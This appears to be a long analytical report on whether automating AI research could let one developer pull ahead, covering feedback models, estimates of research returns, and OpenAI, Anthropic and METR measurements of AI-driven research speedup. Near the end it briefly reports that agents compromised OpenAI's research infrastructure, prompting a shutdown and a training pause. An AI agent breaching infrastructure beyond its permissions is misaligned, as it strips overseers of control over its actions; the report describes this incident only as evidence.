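In Sytsma's model of two economies, feedback also competes with diffusion, but the feedback includes learning from use. Even if the gaps in technology and in use would each close on its own, the leader's advantage can grow because technology and use affect each other. It grows when the strength of technology's effect on use, multiplied by the strength of use's effect on technology, exceeds the product of the rates at which the two gaps would close, provided nothing else limits the leader. In one of Sytsma's examples, the technology gap halves about every five years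 in the absence of other forces. Copying that slow would be much easier to overcome than the copying assumed above, which halves the gap in about five months.

### How a burst of acceleration starts and ends

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds delays, limits and exchanges between several developers. Mikhail Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, asks whether a small improvement in AI leads to a larger or a smaller one in the next round of development. He calculates a reproduction number from three quantities:

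R = χ × a / σ

The gain *a* is how much an improvement in AI would raise the productivity of later research if there were no obstacles. The fraction χ (chi) is the share of that gain that reaches the next system after testing, review and training. The rate σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress becomes harder. If R is above 1, improvements grow from one round to the next, as an epidemic does when each patient infects more than one other person. If R is below 1, the effects of improvements fade.

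In this model, hiring more staff or buying more compute speeds up research but doesn't by itself change R, because the developer also reaches the harder problems sooner. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence of self-amplification. Conversely, a developer whose R had just passed 1 might not visibly accelerate for some time.

The delay between generations limits how fast a burst can go, because each improvement has to pass through experiments, training and testing before it helps to produce the next one. However quickly the research goes, an improvement's effect can't multiply by more than R in each cycle. If R is 2 and the cycle takes six months, the effect can at most double every six months. Ord similarly argues that AI capability cannot grow to infinity by a fixed date unless the time between generations shrinks towards zero. A leader would therefore benefit from a shorter development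 cycle as well as from better researchers.

In Burtsev's model, a burst also ends. As a given set of methods approaches its limit, σ rises until R falls back below 1. A new scientific idea can move the limit and start another burst. Cunningham and colleagues describe two other ways acceleration could be a temporary "growth spurt". First, some algorithms are close to their maximum possible efficiency, and one already at 50% of it can only double. Second, AI may improve one part of the work but not another, and the unimproved part then limits the total gain, as in Amdahl's law.

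Even a short burst of acceleration can matter to rivals. In one of Burtsev's simulations, R rises slightly above 1 and drops back well before the system reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), a broad competence that he places halfway along his scale. The developer still reaches AGI after 12.9 years instead of 24. In the simulation with the strongest feedback, it reaches AGI after 4.5 years and superintelligence, which he places at 80% of the scale, less than six months later. At that speed, a rival six months behind would just be reaching AGI when the leader passed the threshold for superintelligence.

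### When developers speed one another up

Burtsev represents several developers by replacing the single reproduction number with a matrix. Each entry measures how much an improvement at one developer raises later research productivity at the same developer or another, relative to how quickly the recipient's problems are getting harder. The matrix's largest eigenvalue determines whether improvements grow or fade across the field.

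Suppose two developers each have a reproduction number of 0.7. If each works alone, an improvement of size 1 leads to one of 0.7 in the next round, then 0.49, and so on until it fades. If each also passes on 0.4 of its improvements to the other, and both begin with an improvement of 1, each has 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 in the next round and 1.21 in the one after that. The field as a whole can therefore accelerate even though neither developer could alone.

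Burtsev simulates three versions of such a field, counting years from 2026 and measuring research effort relative to a standard level. Each date is when the first developer crosses that threshold.

| Scenario in Burtsev's model | Research effort | Delay between improvements | AGI | Superintelligence | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 years | 16.5 years | 6.1 years |
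| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 years | 12.6 years | 2.8 years |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 year | 9.0 years | 13.4 years | 4.4 years |

In the closed scenario, the leading laboratory starts with a reproduction number of exactly 1, the other two start below 1, and they share little. The gaps between them gradually widen. In the open scenario, all three developers are below 1 but share a great deal. They put in less effort and have longer delays than the closed laboratories, yet produce the first superintelligence almost four years earlier. In the global scenario, rival blocs put in the most effort and exchange some advances slowly and unevenly, which gives the field a combined reproduction number of about 1.15. The blocs reach AGI first, but the open developers overtake them on the way to superintelligence.

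Burtsev says the parameters are illustrative. He based the overall timescale on expert surveys that put AGI around 2050 and chose the strength of the feedback to produce different kinds of behaviour, so the dates should not be read as forecasts. The ranking of the scenarios also depends on how much sharing he assumed in each. The more general result, that shared advances can make a whole field accelerate when no single developer could on its own, follows from the model's structure rather than from those choices.

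This is a problem for a leader that hopes to win through secrecy. If one of the two hypothetical developers stops sharing but still learns from the other, improvements can no longer circulate between them. They pass from the open developer to the secretive one and fade there, because its own number is only 0.7. The secretive developer still gets more from its rival than it gives, but it has stopped the acceleration that both depended on.

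Secrecy works better for a leader that can accelerate alone. Suppose each round of the leader's gains leads to gains 1.2 times as large in the next round, while the follower's own multiplier stays at 0.7. If 40% of the leader's improvements leak, the follower's gains settle at 80% of the size of the leader's. If only 10% leak, they settle at 20%. In both cases, both developers' gains then grow by 20% each round, so even a small leak lets the follower match the leader's growth rate, though its gains remain much smaller.

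Followers can also share with one another and leave the leader out. Forethought considers this possibility for countries, assuming that larger economies grow faster. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if the countries producing the rest traded freely with one another, they would together outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of the world's output to pull away from everyone else. Forethought thinks the country leading in AI could reach that share, but would probably also have to make a concerted effort to stop others from copying its technology.

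## Is the feedback from AI to AI research strong enough?

In Ord's equation, automated research accelerates by itself if λ, the benefit of extra research labour, is greater than β, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Past data can't separate λ from β, but they can give the ratio λ/β, which economists call *r*, the returns to software research. Research accelerates by itself when *r* is above 1. When AI efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If *r* is 2, efficiency doubles twice each time cumulative research doubles.

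Researchers can estimate *r* from the record of human research before anyone has automated it, but they have to assume that automated researchers would face the same returns.

### A fizzle or an explosion

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the threshold with a toy example. An AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers its efficiency doubles, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next two doublings take six and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the next two instead take three and 4.5 papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress would become infinitely fast after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows by less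 than a factor of two. The first case corresponds to an *r* of about 0.6 and the second to about 1.7.

The value of *r* makes a large difference to a lead. If AI has taken over all the research and the first doubling of efficiency takes a month, Eth and Davidson calculate that the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days with *r* at 0.7, and 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days with *r* at 3. In both cases, a rival that follows the same path 30 days later starts when the leader is twice as efficient. When the leader completes its fifth doubling, it is only about 1.2 times as efficient as the rival if *r* is 0.7, but about ten times as efficient if *r* is 3.

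Even if progress fizzles, the leader could still pull ahead of a rival that had not automated its research. With *r* at 0.7, the leader becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson estimate that human researchers have recently doubled efficiency about every six months, which is a factor of four per year.

### Estimates of *r*

Eth and Davidson collected estimates from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI.

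| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by data needed | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant to frontier AI. The efficiency of training these systems doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and Epoch AI compared this with growth in the number of researchers in the field. The uncertainty range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so even with the best of these estimates, *r* could be on either side of the threshold. The figure for algorithms in general is much rougher. Eth and Davidson divided a typical improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

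The table does not include language modelling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists a later estimate of 1.9 for language models, with a range of 1.1 to 3.2.

Using such figures to predict what automated researchers would do has several problems. The image-recognition data measure the cost of training a system, but the number of AI researchers a company can employ depends on the cost of running one. A headcount also leaves out any change in the researchers' average ability. The most serious problem is that computing power was growing throughout the period. Researchers could run more experiments each year, and each new size of hardware gave them easy improvements that nobody had looked for. If software has to improve on a fixed stock of chips, both advantages disappear.

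Eth and Davidson first estimated *r* for AI software at about 1 to 4. This was higher than an estimate from the image-recognition data alone, because those data leave out improvements in post-training and new abilities. To allow for fixed hardware, they then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2.

### Simulating the first year

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, uses *r* to simulate what happens after full automation. The simulation starts when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and it holds the company's compute fixed. Each time software doubles, a formula gives how long the next doubling will take. The simulation lowers *r* a little at each step, so that *r* reaches zero when software can improve no further.

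Davidson and Houlden have to supply four inputs, and they draw each at random from a range because they don't know the true values.

| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to software research, *r* | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 factors of ten | 11 |
| Exponent on parallel labour | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

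The last input accounts for duplicated work and the need to run experiments. If its value is 0.3, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 23%.

The simulations give about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten. The chances of the same progress within four months are about 40% and 10%. A year of progress here means a year of overall progress at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden assume that software and compute each contributed half of recent progress, so software alone has to make six years of its usual progress to produce three years of overall progress.

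The median *r* of 1.2 depends heavily on judgement. Davidson and Houlden start from 1.4, the figure for image recognition. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also allows a company to train smarter models, and raise it to 4 for improvements in post-training. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments no longer grows, to 1.7 because the hardware stays the same size, and to 1.2 because people will use up some of the easy ideas before full automation. The upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel, but without the doubling for smarter models, the same steps would end at about 0.6, well below the threshold.

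The distance to the limits is even less certain. The authors assume that training an automated researcher will take about 10,000 times as many calculations as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. They then guess how much better a system could learn than a brain does, for instance with better data or without the physical constraints on neurons. The possible gains they list come to as much as 14 factors of ten, but they cut this to 10 factors because the total seemed extremely high and they might have counted some gains twice. They describe the whole model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers.

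The immediate speed-up may matter more to a lead than the feedback does. With the median inputs, *r* falls below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limits, an improvement of somewhat less than a hundredfold. After that, the ratio between a leader and a rival on the same path shrinks, although both still move much faster than they did with human researchers.

Copying could cancel the feedback even before that. The median inputs imply a φ of 1.05. After an eightfold speed-up, software that had doubled every three months would double about every 11 days, and the feedback would widen a small gap at a rate of about 1.1 a year. Copying at the previous section's illustrative rate of 1.6 a year would still close the gap. With *r* at 3.6, the top of the range, the feedback would widen the gap at about 4.8 a year and far outpace copying. On the median estimates, the leader's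 main advantage would be the period in which it had automated research and its rivals had not.

### Has AI passed the threshold already?

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback is with the models companies have now. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines a model's results on many benchmarks. On this scale, Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

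return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency

The return to research is the same ratio as *r*. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it is about 1, because by their figures algorithmic efficiency has been tripling each year, as have research staff and experimental compute.

Capability's response to efficiency is estimated at about 6.5. This is the slope of a line relating models' ECI scores to the natural logarithm of their training compute, and using it for efficiency assumes that better algorithms raise capability just as extra compute does. With that slope, a tenfold increase in compute or efficiency adds 15 points, and a one-point gain takes an increase of roughly 15%.

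To gain another ECI point, a company has to make its algorithms about 15% more efficient. With a return of 1, this takes about 15% more research effort. The feedback can sustain itself only if the AI supplies that extra effort, which means each point must make research at least 15% more productive.

There is almost no direct evidence of how much a point adds, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. They start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its programming tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey published with another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points gives an estimate of 9% per point, compounded. To reach 15% per point, the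 engineers would have had to become about ten times as productive.

Even 9% may be too high. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains. Technical workers in a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4% per point. Engineers' work is also just one input to research, so research as a whole speeds up less than their work does.

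However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models probably add more per point than the earlier ones did. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose the first eight of the 16 points raised productivity by only 20% in total. The last eight would then have added about 16% each, which is above the threshold. So if the fourfold figure is right, the feedback loop could recently have become self-sustaining even though the average is 9%.

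The threshold is also uncertain. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated software progress at around tenfold a year instead of threefold, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. If research inputs had still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the estimate of 9%. But research inputs may also have grown faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

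Ho also suspects that research contributed less to past progress than people usually assume. He cites experiments that compared an older type of language model with a transformer, the design behind today's models. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to match the older design in a small training run, but 26 times less in a run 30 times as large. Developers could therefore have gained efficiency just by using the same invention in larger training runs. If much of the measured progress came this way, automated researchers with a fixed amount of compute would achieve less than the historical record suggests. Copying would also help a smaller rival less, because the leader's methods would save less compute in smaller training runs.

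A company can benefit from a better model even if the feedback is below the threshold. If each point makes research 9% faster, a company whose private model is five points better than any its rivals could use would do research about 1.5 times as fast. In the previous section's imitation model, this would lengthen a three-month lag to four and a half months, and the lag would stay there unless the difference between the AI models grew.

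### More researchers or better ones?

Most of these estimates treat a larger number of AI researchers as a substitute for better ones. Tadepalli, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, objects that no number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Ord says that models in which only efficiency improves describe an explosion in the amount of labour. He sees them as something of a lower bound because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

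Tadepalli's model divides AI research into many tasks and tracks AI's capability, which is the share of tasks it can do, and its efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Self-sustaining acceleration requires progress in both. If efficiency rises quickly but AI is slow to learn the tasks that only humans can do, those tasks limit the whole project. If AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more of them.

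Each kind of progress has its own version of *r*, and both must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the logarithm of yearly efficiency growth (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of yearly growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold) and gets 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli starts with the length of the longest tasks that a model can complete half the time, which METR measures by how long the tasks take a skilled person. This length had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the growth to software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs a human. The resulting *r* is 3.45.

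Both range widely, from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and the model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments. More robustly, efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs, compared with 24% for knowing all the other inputs.

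If the weaker *r* is close to 1, two developers with the same resources would keep roughly the same ratio between them. Small differences in compute or in access to each other's discoveries would then determine whether the lead grew. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a leader had crossed the threshold, since they lack good data on efficiency inside the companies.

### A surge that stalls

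The calculations above assume fairly smooth progress, but AI may get much better at some kinds of research than at others. It tends to improve fastest where checking an answer is quick. For example, a program can immediately measure whether new code runs faster, but finding out whether a new architecture will produce a better model takes far longer.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow capabilities that help AI find better algorithms from the broad ones that are useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. A developer's algorithms could improve faster and faster while its products improved at an ordinary pace, perhaps because broad skills depend on data that are hard to collect. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration. Narrow acceleration would probably also bring rapid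 progress in mathematics, games and other fields where answers are easy to check.

The leader could then be far ahead at programming and mathematics but about level with its rivals at most other work. Customers might barely notice the difference. However, the narrow lead could suddenly become a broad one if the AI found, for instance, a way for models to learn new skills from very few examples.

Uneven progress can also produce a temporary growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, the total compute needed falls to 55% of what it was, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Even making it a million times as efficient wouldn't quite double overall efficiency.

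METR found signs of this pattern in an experiment where AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. The returns fell much faster than they did for human labour.

In the example with two processes, the leader can gain at most a factor of two. A rival that automates the same half of the work a few months later gets the same benefit and catches up, even if the leader has kept every detail secret. To stay ahead, the leader would have to use its temporary advantage to solve the part that AI couldn't improve, starting another spurt before its rivals finish the first.

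### Feedback through other industries

Even if software research falls short of the threshold on its own, it could still accelerate with help from other fields and from economic growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an innovation network, in which research in one field makes research in others more productive. For example, better AI software can help engineers design better chips, which speed up software research. Higher economic output also pays for more research, creating a second feedback loop. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

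In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. As with Ord's equation, "infinite" is best read as very rapid. The result holds even if there are tasks AI can't yet do, as long as automation spreads quickly enough.

The technological loop would add less to a single developer's lead than feedback within its own software research. Chip companies also sell to the leader's rivals, so a better chip can speed up the whole field. Six years would also give followers far more time to automate than the months in Davidson and Houlden's simulations.

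The economic loop could favour the leader more directly, since a single company can also turn revenue into compute. But according to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies currently fund their research mostly through outside investment, so their budgets depend heavily on what investors expect. A company that persuaded investors it was about to pull far ahead could therefore buy extra compute before its research had accelerated.

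## How much AI research do AI systems do today?

By late 2026, AI systems were doing much of the practical work of AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic, including most of the programming at Anthropic. People still chose most of the ideas and judged the value of the results. Some of the evidence comes from the companies, which can see all of their own work but choose what to publish. The rest comes mainly from METR, an evaluation group that depends on the companies for access to their data.

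### OpenAI's figures

When OpenAI announced its "automated research intern" in September, it published figures on how its researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write code, run it and fix problems over many steps. By mid-August, the research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people had worked. These figures, like the hundredfold rise in the share of research compute used for internal coding, measure how much the company uses its agents, not how much they achieve. A day of agent time may produce more than a day of human work or nothing useful, and the hundredfold rise may have started from a very small share.

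OpenAI also estimates how often the agents succeed. For each task that researchers gave to agents, an AI classifier estimates how long it would have taken a person and labels the outcome where there is enough evidence. In November, OpenAI published new estimates in *The jagged frontier*, using an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, by these estimates, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

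Success also depended on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. The figures overstate the improvement since March if researchers have learned which jobs agents do well, and understate it if they have started handing over harder jobs.

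According to the September report, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months. OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by research activity. Code was the largest category in January. By August, agents were also producing much more technical help and monitoring, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of their output. OpenAI hopes to build a system by March 2028 that can advance deep learning and alignment research itself, under human supervision.

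For the November report, OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. On that estimate, six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without them. Answers to hypothetical questions like this may not be very accurate, but they imply a much smaller benefit than the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's staff reported.

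### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models were leading 26% of the company's model research and development. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains that Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while people supervise, which is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale.

A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model then rated the level of AI involvement. In February, Claude had led less than 1%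 of the work. By August, it was at least collaborating on more than 90% of the work, though it did none of it fully autonomously.

Claude's judgement of its own contribution could be biased. The 26% also can't be converted directly into a research speedup. If Claude did that part instantly and gave no help with the rest, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speedup to about 1.35 times. The true speedup could be higher because Claude helps with most of the remaining work too, or lower because the work it leads still takes time.

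Anthropic had also reported in June that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that the amount of research need not have risen nearly as much. Suppose each piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work, such as planning and analysis, and an engineer used to spend half the day on that work. Even if coding became instant, the engineer could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that engineers now write a lot of code that they previously would not have bothered with, such as quick tests of unlikely ideas.

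The fourfold gain in output is the median estimate given by 130 Anthropic research staff in a poll. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already objected to the company's use of a staff survey. METR criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Testing the models directly avoids this problem. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* describes two tests from Anthropic's June report. In one, Anthropic gives each model the code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

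The other test measured judgement. Anthropic took research sessions in which a person had made a wrong turn, and showed Claude what had happened up to that point. Mythos Preview chose a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. This suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, although much more slowly than its ability to speed up code. It doesn't show that Claude generally has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic selected moments when the researcher had gone wrong.

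### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team, which was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

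METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

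A company can also speed up by using more compute or hiring more people. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast.

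Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind this estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions. It also found that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have resolved the uncertainty.

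Anthropic's private estimate of how much AI speeds up its research was close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought it plausible that the real figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

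### Can AI produce new research ideas?

Much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers, and Lorica notes it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year.

Researchers such as Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, have tried for years to get AI models to train and improve new AI systems. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in the ABC News article that these efforts had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. METR's experiment with a small language model fits that description, since the agents made easy early gains that then levelled off. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, thinks AI companies are now much closer to such leaps. He pointed to Anthropic's figures, but these measure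 how much of the work Claude does, not how original its ideas are.

### Why the results are compatible

Anthropic's and OpenAI's results are hard to compare because their tasks and scoring differ. Claude speeds up training code far more than a skilled person does in four to eight hours, while OpenAI's agents complete slightly less than half of tasks that take two to four hours. Anthropic's test has a fixed goal and a result that a program can measure, whereas an OpenAI researcher's request may depend on months of earlier work, unwritten preferences and a large body of internal software. OpenAI's figure also counts only tasks completed without human help, and a researcher may step in to save time even if the agent could eventually have finished alone.

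AI systems have become good at execution faster than at choosing and judging ideas. Anthropic's two tests fit this pattern, and so does the tiny share of planning in the output of OpenAI's agents. An agent can check immediately whether a change makes code run faster, but it may need a long series of experiments to find out whether a research idea was worth pursuing.

This also explains how a company can produce eight times as much code yet improve its models only about twice as fast. Extra code lets researchers test more ideas, but the additional ideas are likely to be worse than the ones they would have tested anyway. People still have to interpret the results, and large experiments take time to run. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects those tasks to become the main bottlenecks.

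The division between execution and judgement isn't exact. Writing code to run models for users is execution, and OpenAI's agents usually fail at it. Researchers also exercise judgement in small ways throughout an experiment, such as when they notice that a result looks too good. An agent that doesn't notice this can waste the experiment even if it executes every step competently.

AI that is mainly good at implementing ideas could help followers as much as leaders. A follower that knows which idea worked mostly needs to implement it, while a leader first has to find it among many bad ones. If agents improve faster at implementation than at invention, the rate of copying in the imitation model could rise at least as fast as the leader's rate of discovery.

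### Do the leading developers differ?

In the imitation model, automation lengthens the lag only if one developer gains more from it than its rivals. If AI made the leader's progress 1.8 times as fast and did not speed up the follower, a lag of three months would grow to five.

There are not enough comparable figures to tell whether any developer has such an advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Epoch AI's work on measuring automation, but OpenAI sorts its agents' output by Epoch AI's categories of research activity, while Anthropic grades tasks by Epoch AI's levels of automation. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate for tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, whereas Anthropic's 26% is a share of all the company's research work, including work that researchers might never give to an agent. The larger number doesn't mean that OpenAI has automated more.

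METR estimated an acceleration of 1.9 times for Anthropic's models alone, and 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. These estimates could differ even if automation had sped up Anthropic no more than its competitors. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

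Even less is known about other developers. Elon Musk said in March that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" as his company xAI improved its Grok models, according to ABC News, but he gave no measurement to compare with Anthropic's or OpenAI's. A full comparison would also need figures from Google and the leading Chinese developers.

Levels of automation are changing so quickly that differences between measurement dates could easily be mistaken for differences between companies. At Anthropic, the share of work led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. At OpenAI, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October, though EconoTimes notes that part of the increase may come from switching to more expensive models. A developer six months behind Anthropic in automation would have had almost no AI-led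 research in August, but could have reached Anthropic's August level by the following February.

Rivals can also buy much of the same help, so a lasting difference would probably have to come from stronger models that a developer keeps to itself, or from better ways of using them. But a developer may not be able to use its strongest models freely. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August, it restricted work on its Astra model because of possible cyber capabilities, and the computing hardware assigned to Astra-class training and experiments fell by 59% in the following week. Most of the freed hardware went to work on other models, so the main effect was to redirect research.

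Outsiders would need the same measurements from every leading company, taken on the same dates and covering unreleased models, to tell whether one developer was pulling away. They would also need to know how much each company's research sped up, since AI can perform a larger share of tasks without much effect on the pace. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor its figures, and OpenAI wants governments to require companies to track their progress publicly. But Anthropic told METR that its redactions removed information that could help other developers go faster. A leading developer may therefore be least willing to publish the details that would reveal its lead.

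## Does scarce compute hold back the leader or its rivals?

Outsiders struggle to see how far a company has automated its research, but they can estimate how many chips it has, and the chips may matter more. Even in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's automated researchers have to wait for compute to run their experiments. If a company added a million automated researchers without adding any chips, most of them might do little but wait for compute.

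In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson sets out the objection that limited compute would slow automated AI research, then argues against it. According to the objection, developers usually have to run an experiment to find out whether an idea works. Extra researchers add little once experiments are well planned and waste less compute. Progress would then slow because each new improvement takes more experiments than the last.

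Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three uses of compute: running experiments, running the automated researchers, and training the finished models. A shortage of compute for any of these could hold research back, and a company that runs more automated researchers has fewer chips left for their experiments.

### Substitutes and complements

Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments a week and each researcher designs one a week. With 100 researchers, the chips are always busy. If the company hires 900 more, it still runs only 100 experiments a week. Labour and compute are then complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. But if the larger team could design equally informative experiments that needed a tenth of the compute, the company could run 1,000 a week. Labour and compute would then be substitutes, because the extra researchers would have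 replaced extra chips.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. It is the percentage by which companies change their ratio of compute to labour when the relative price of the two changes by 1%. If it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes. If it is below 1, they are complements, and no amount of labour can push the speed of research past a fixed ceiling. The standard formula gives these speeds when compute stays fixed and both inputs start out equally important:

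| Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 100 times the labour | Speed with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 3.9 times | 5.6 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 24 times | 32 times |
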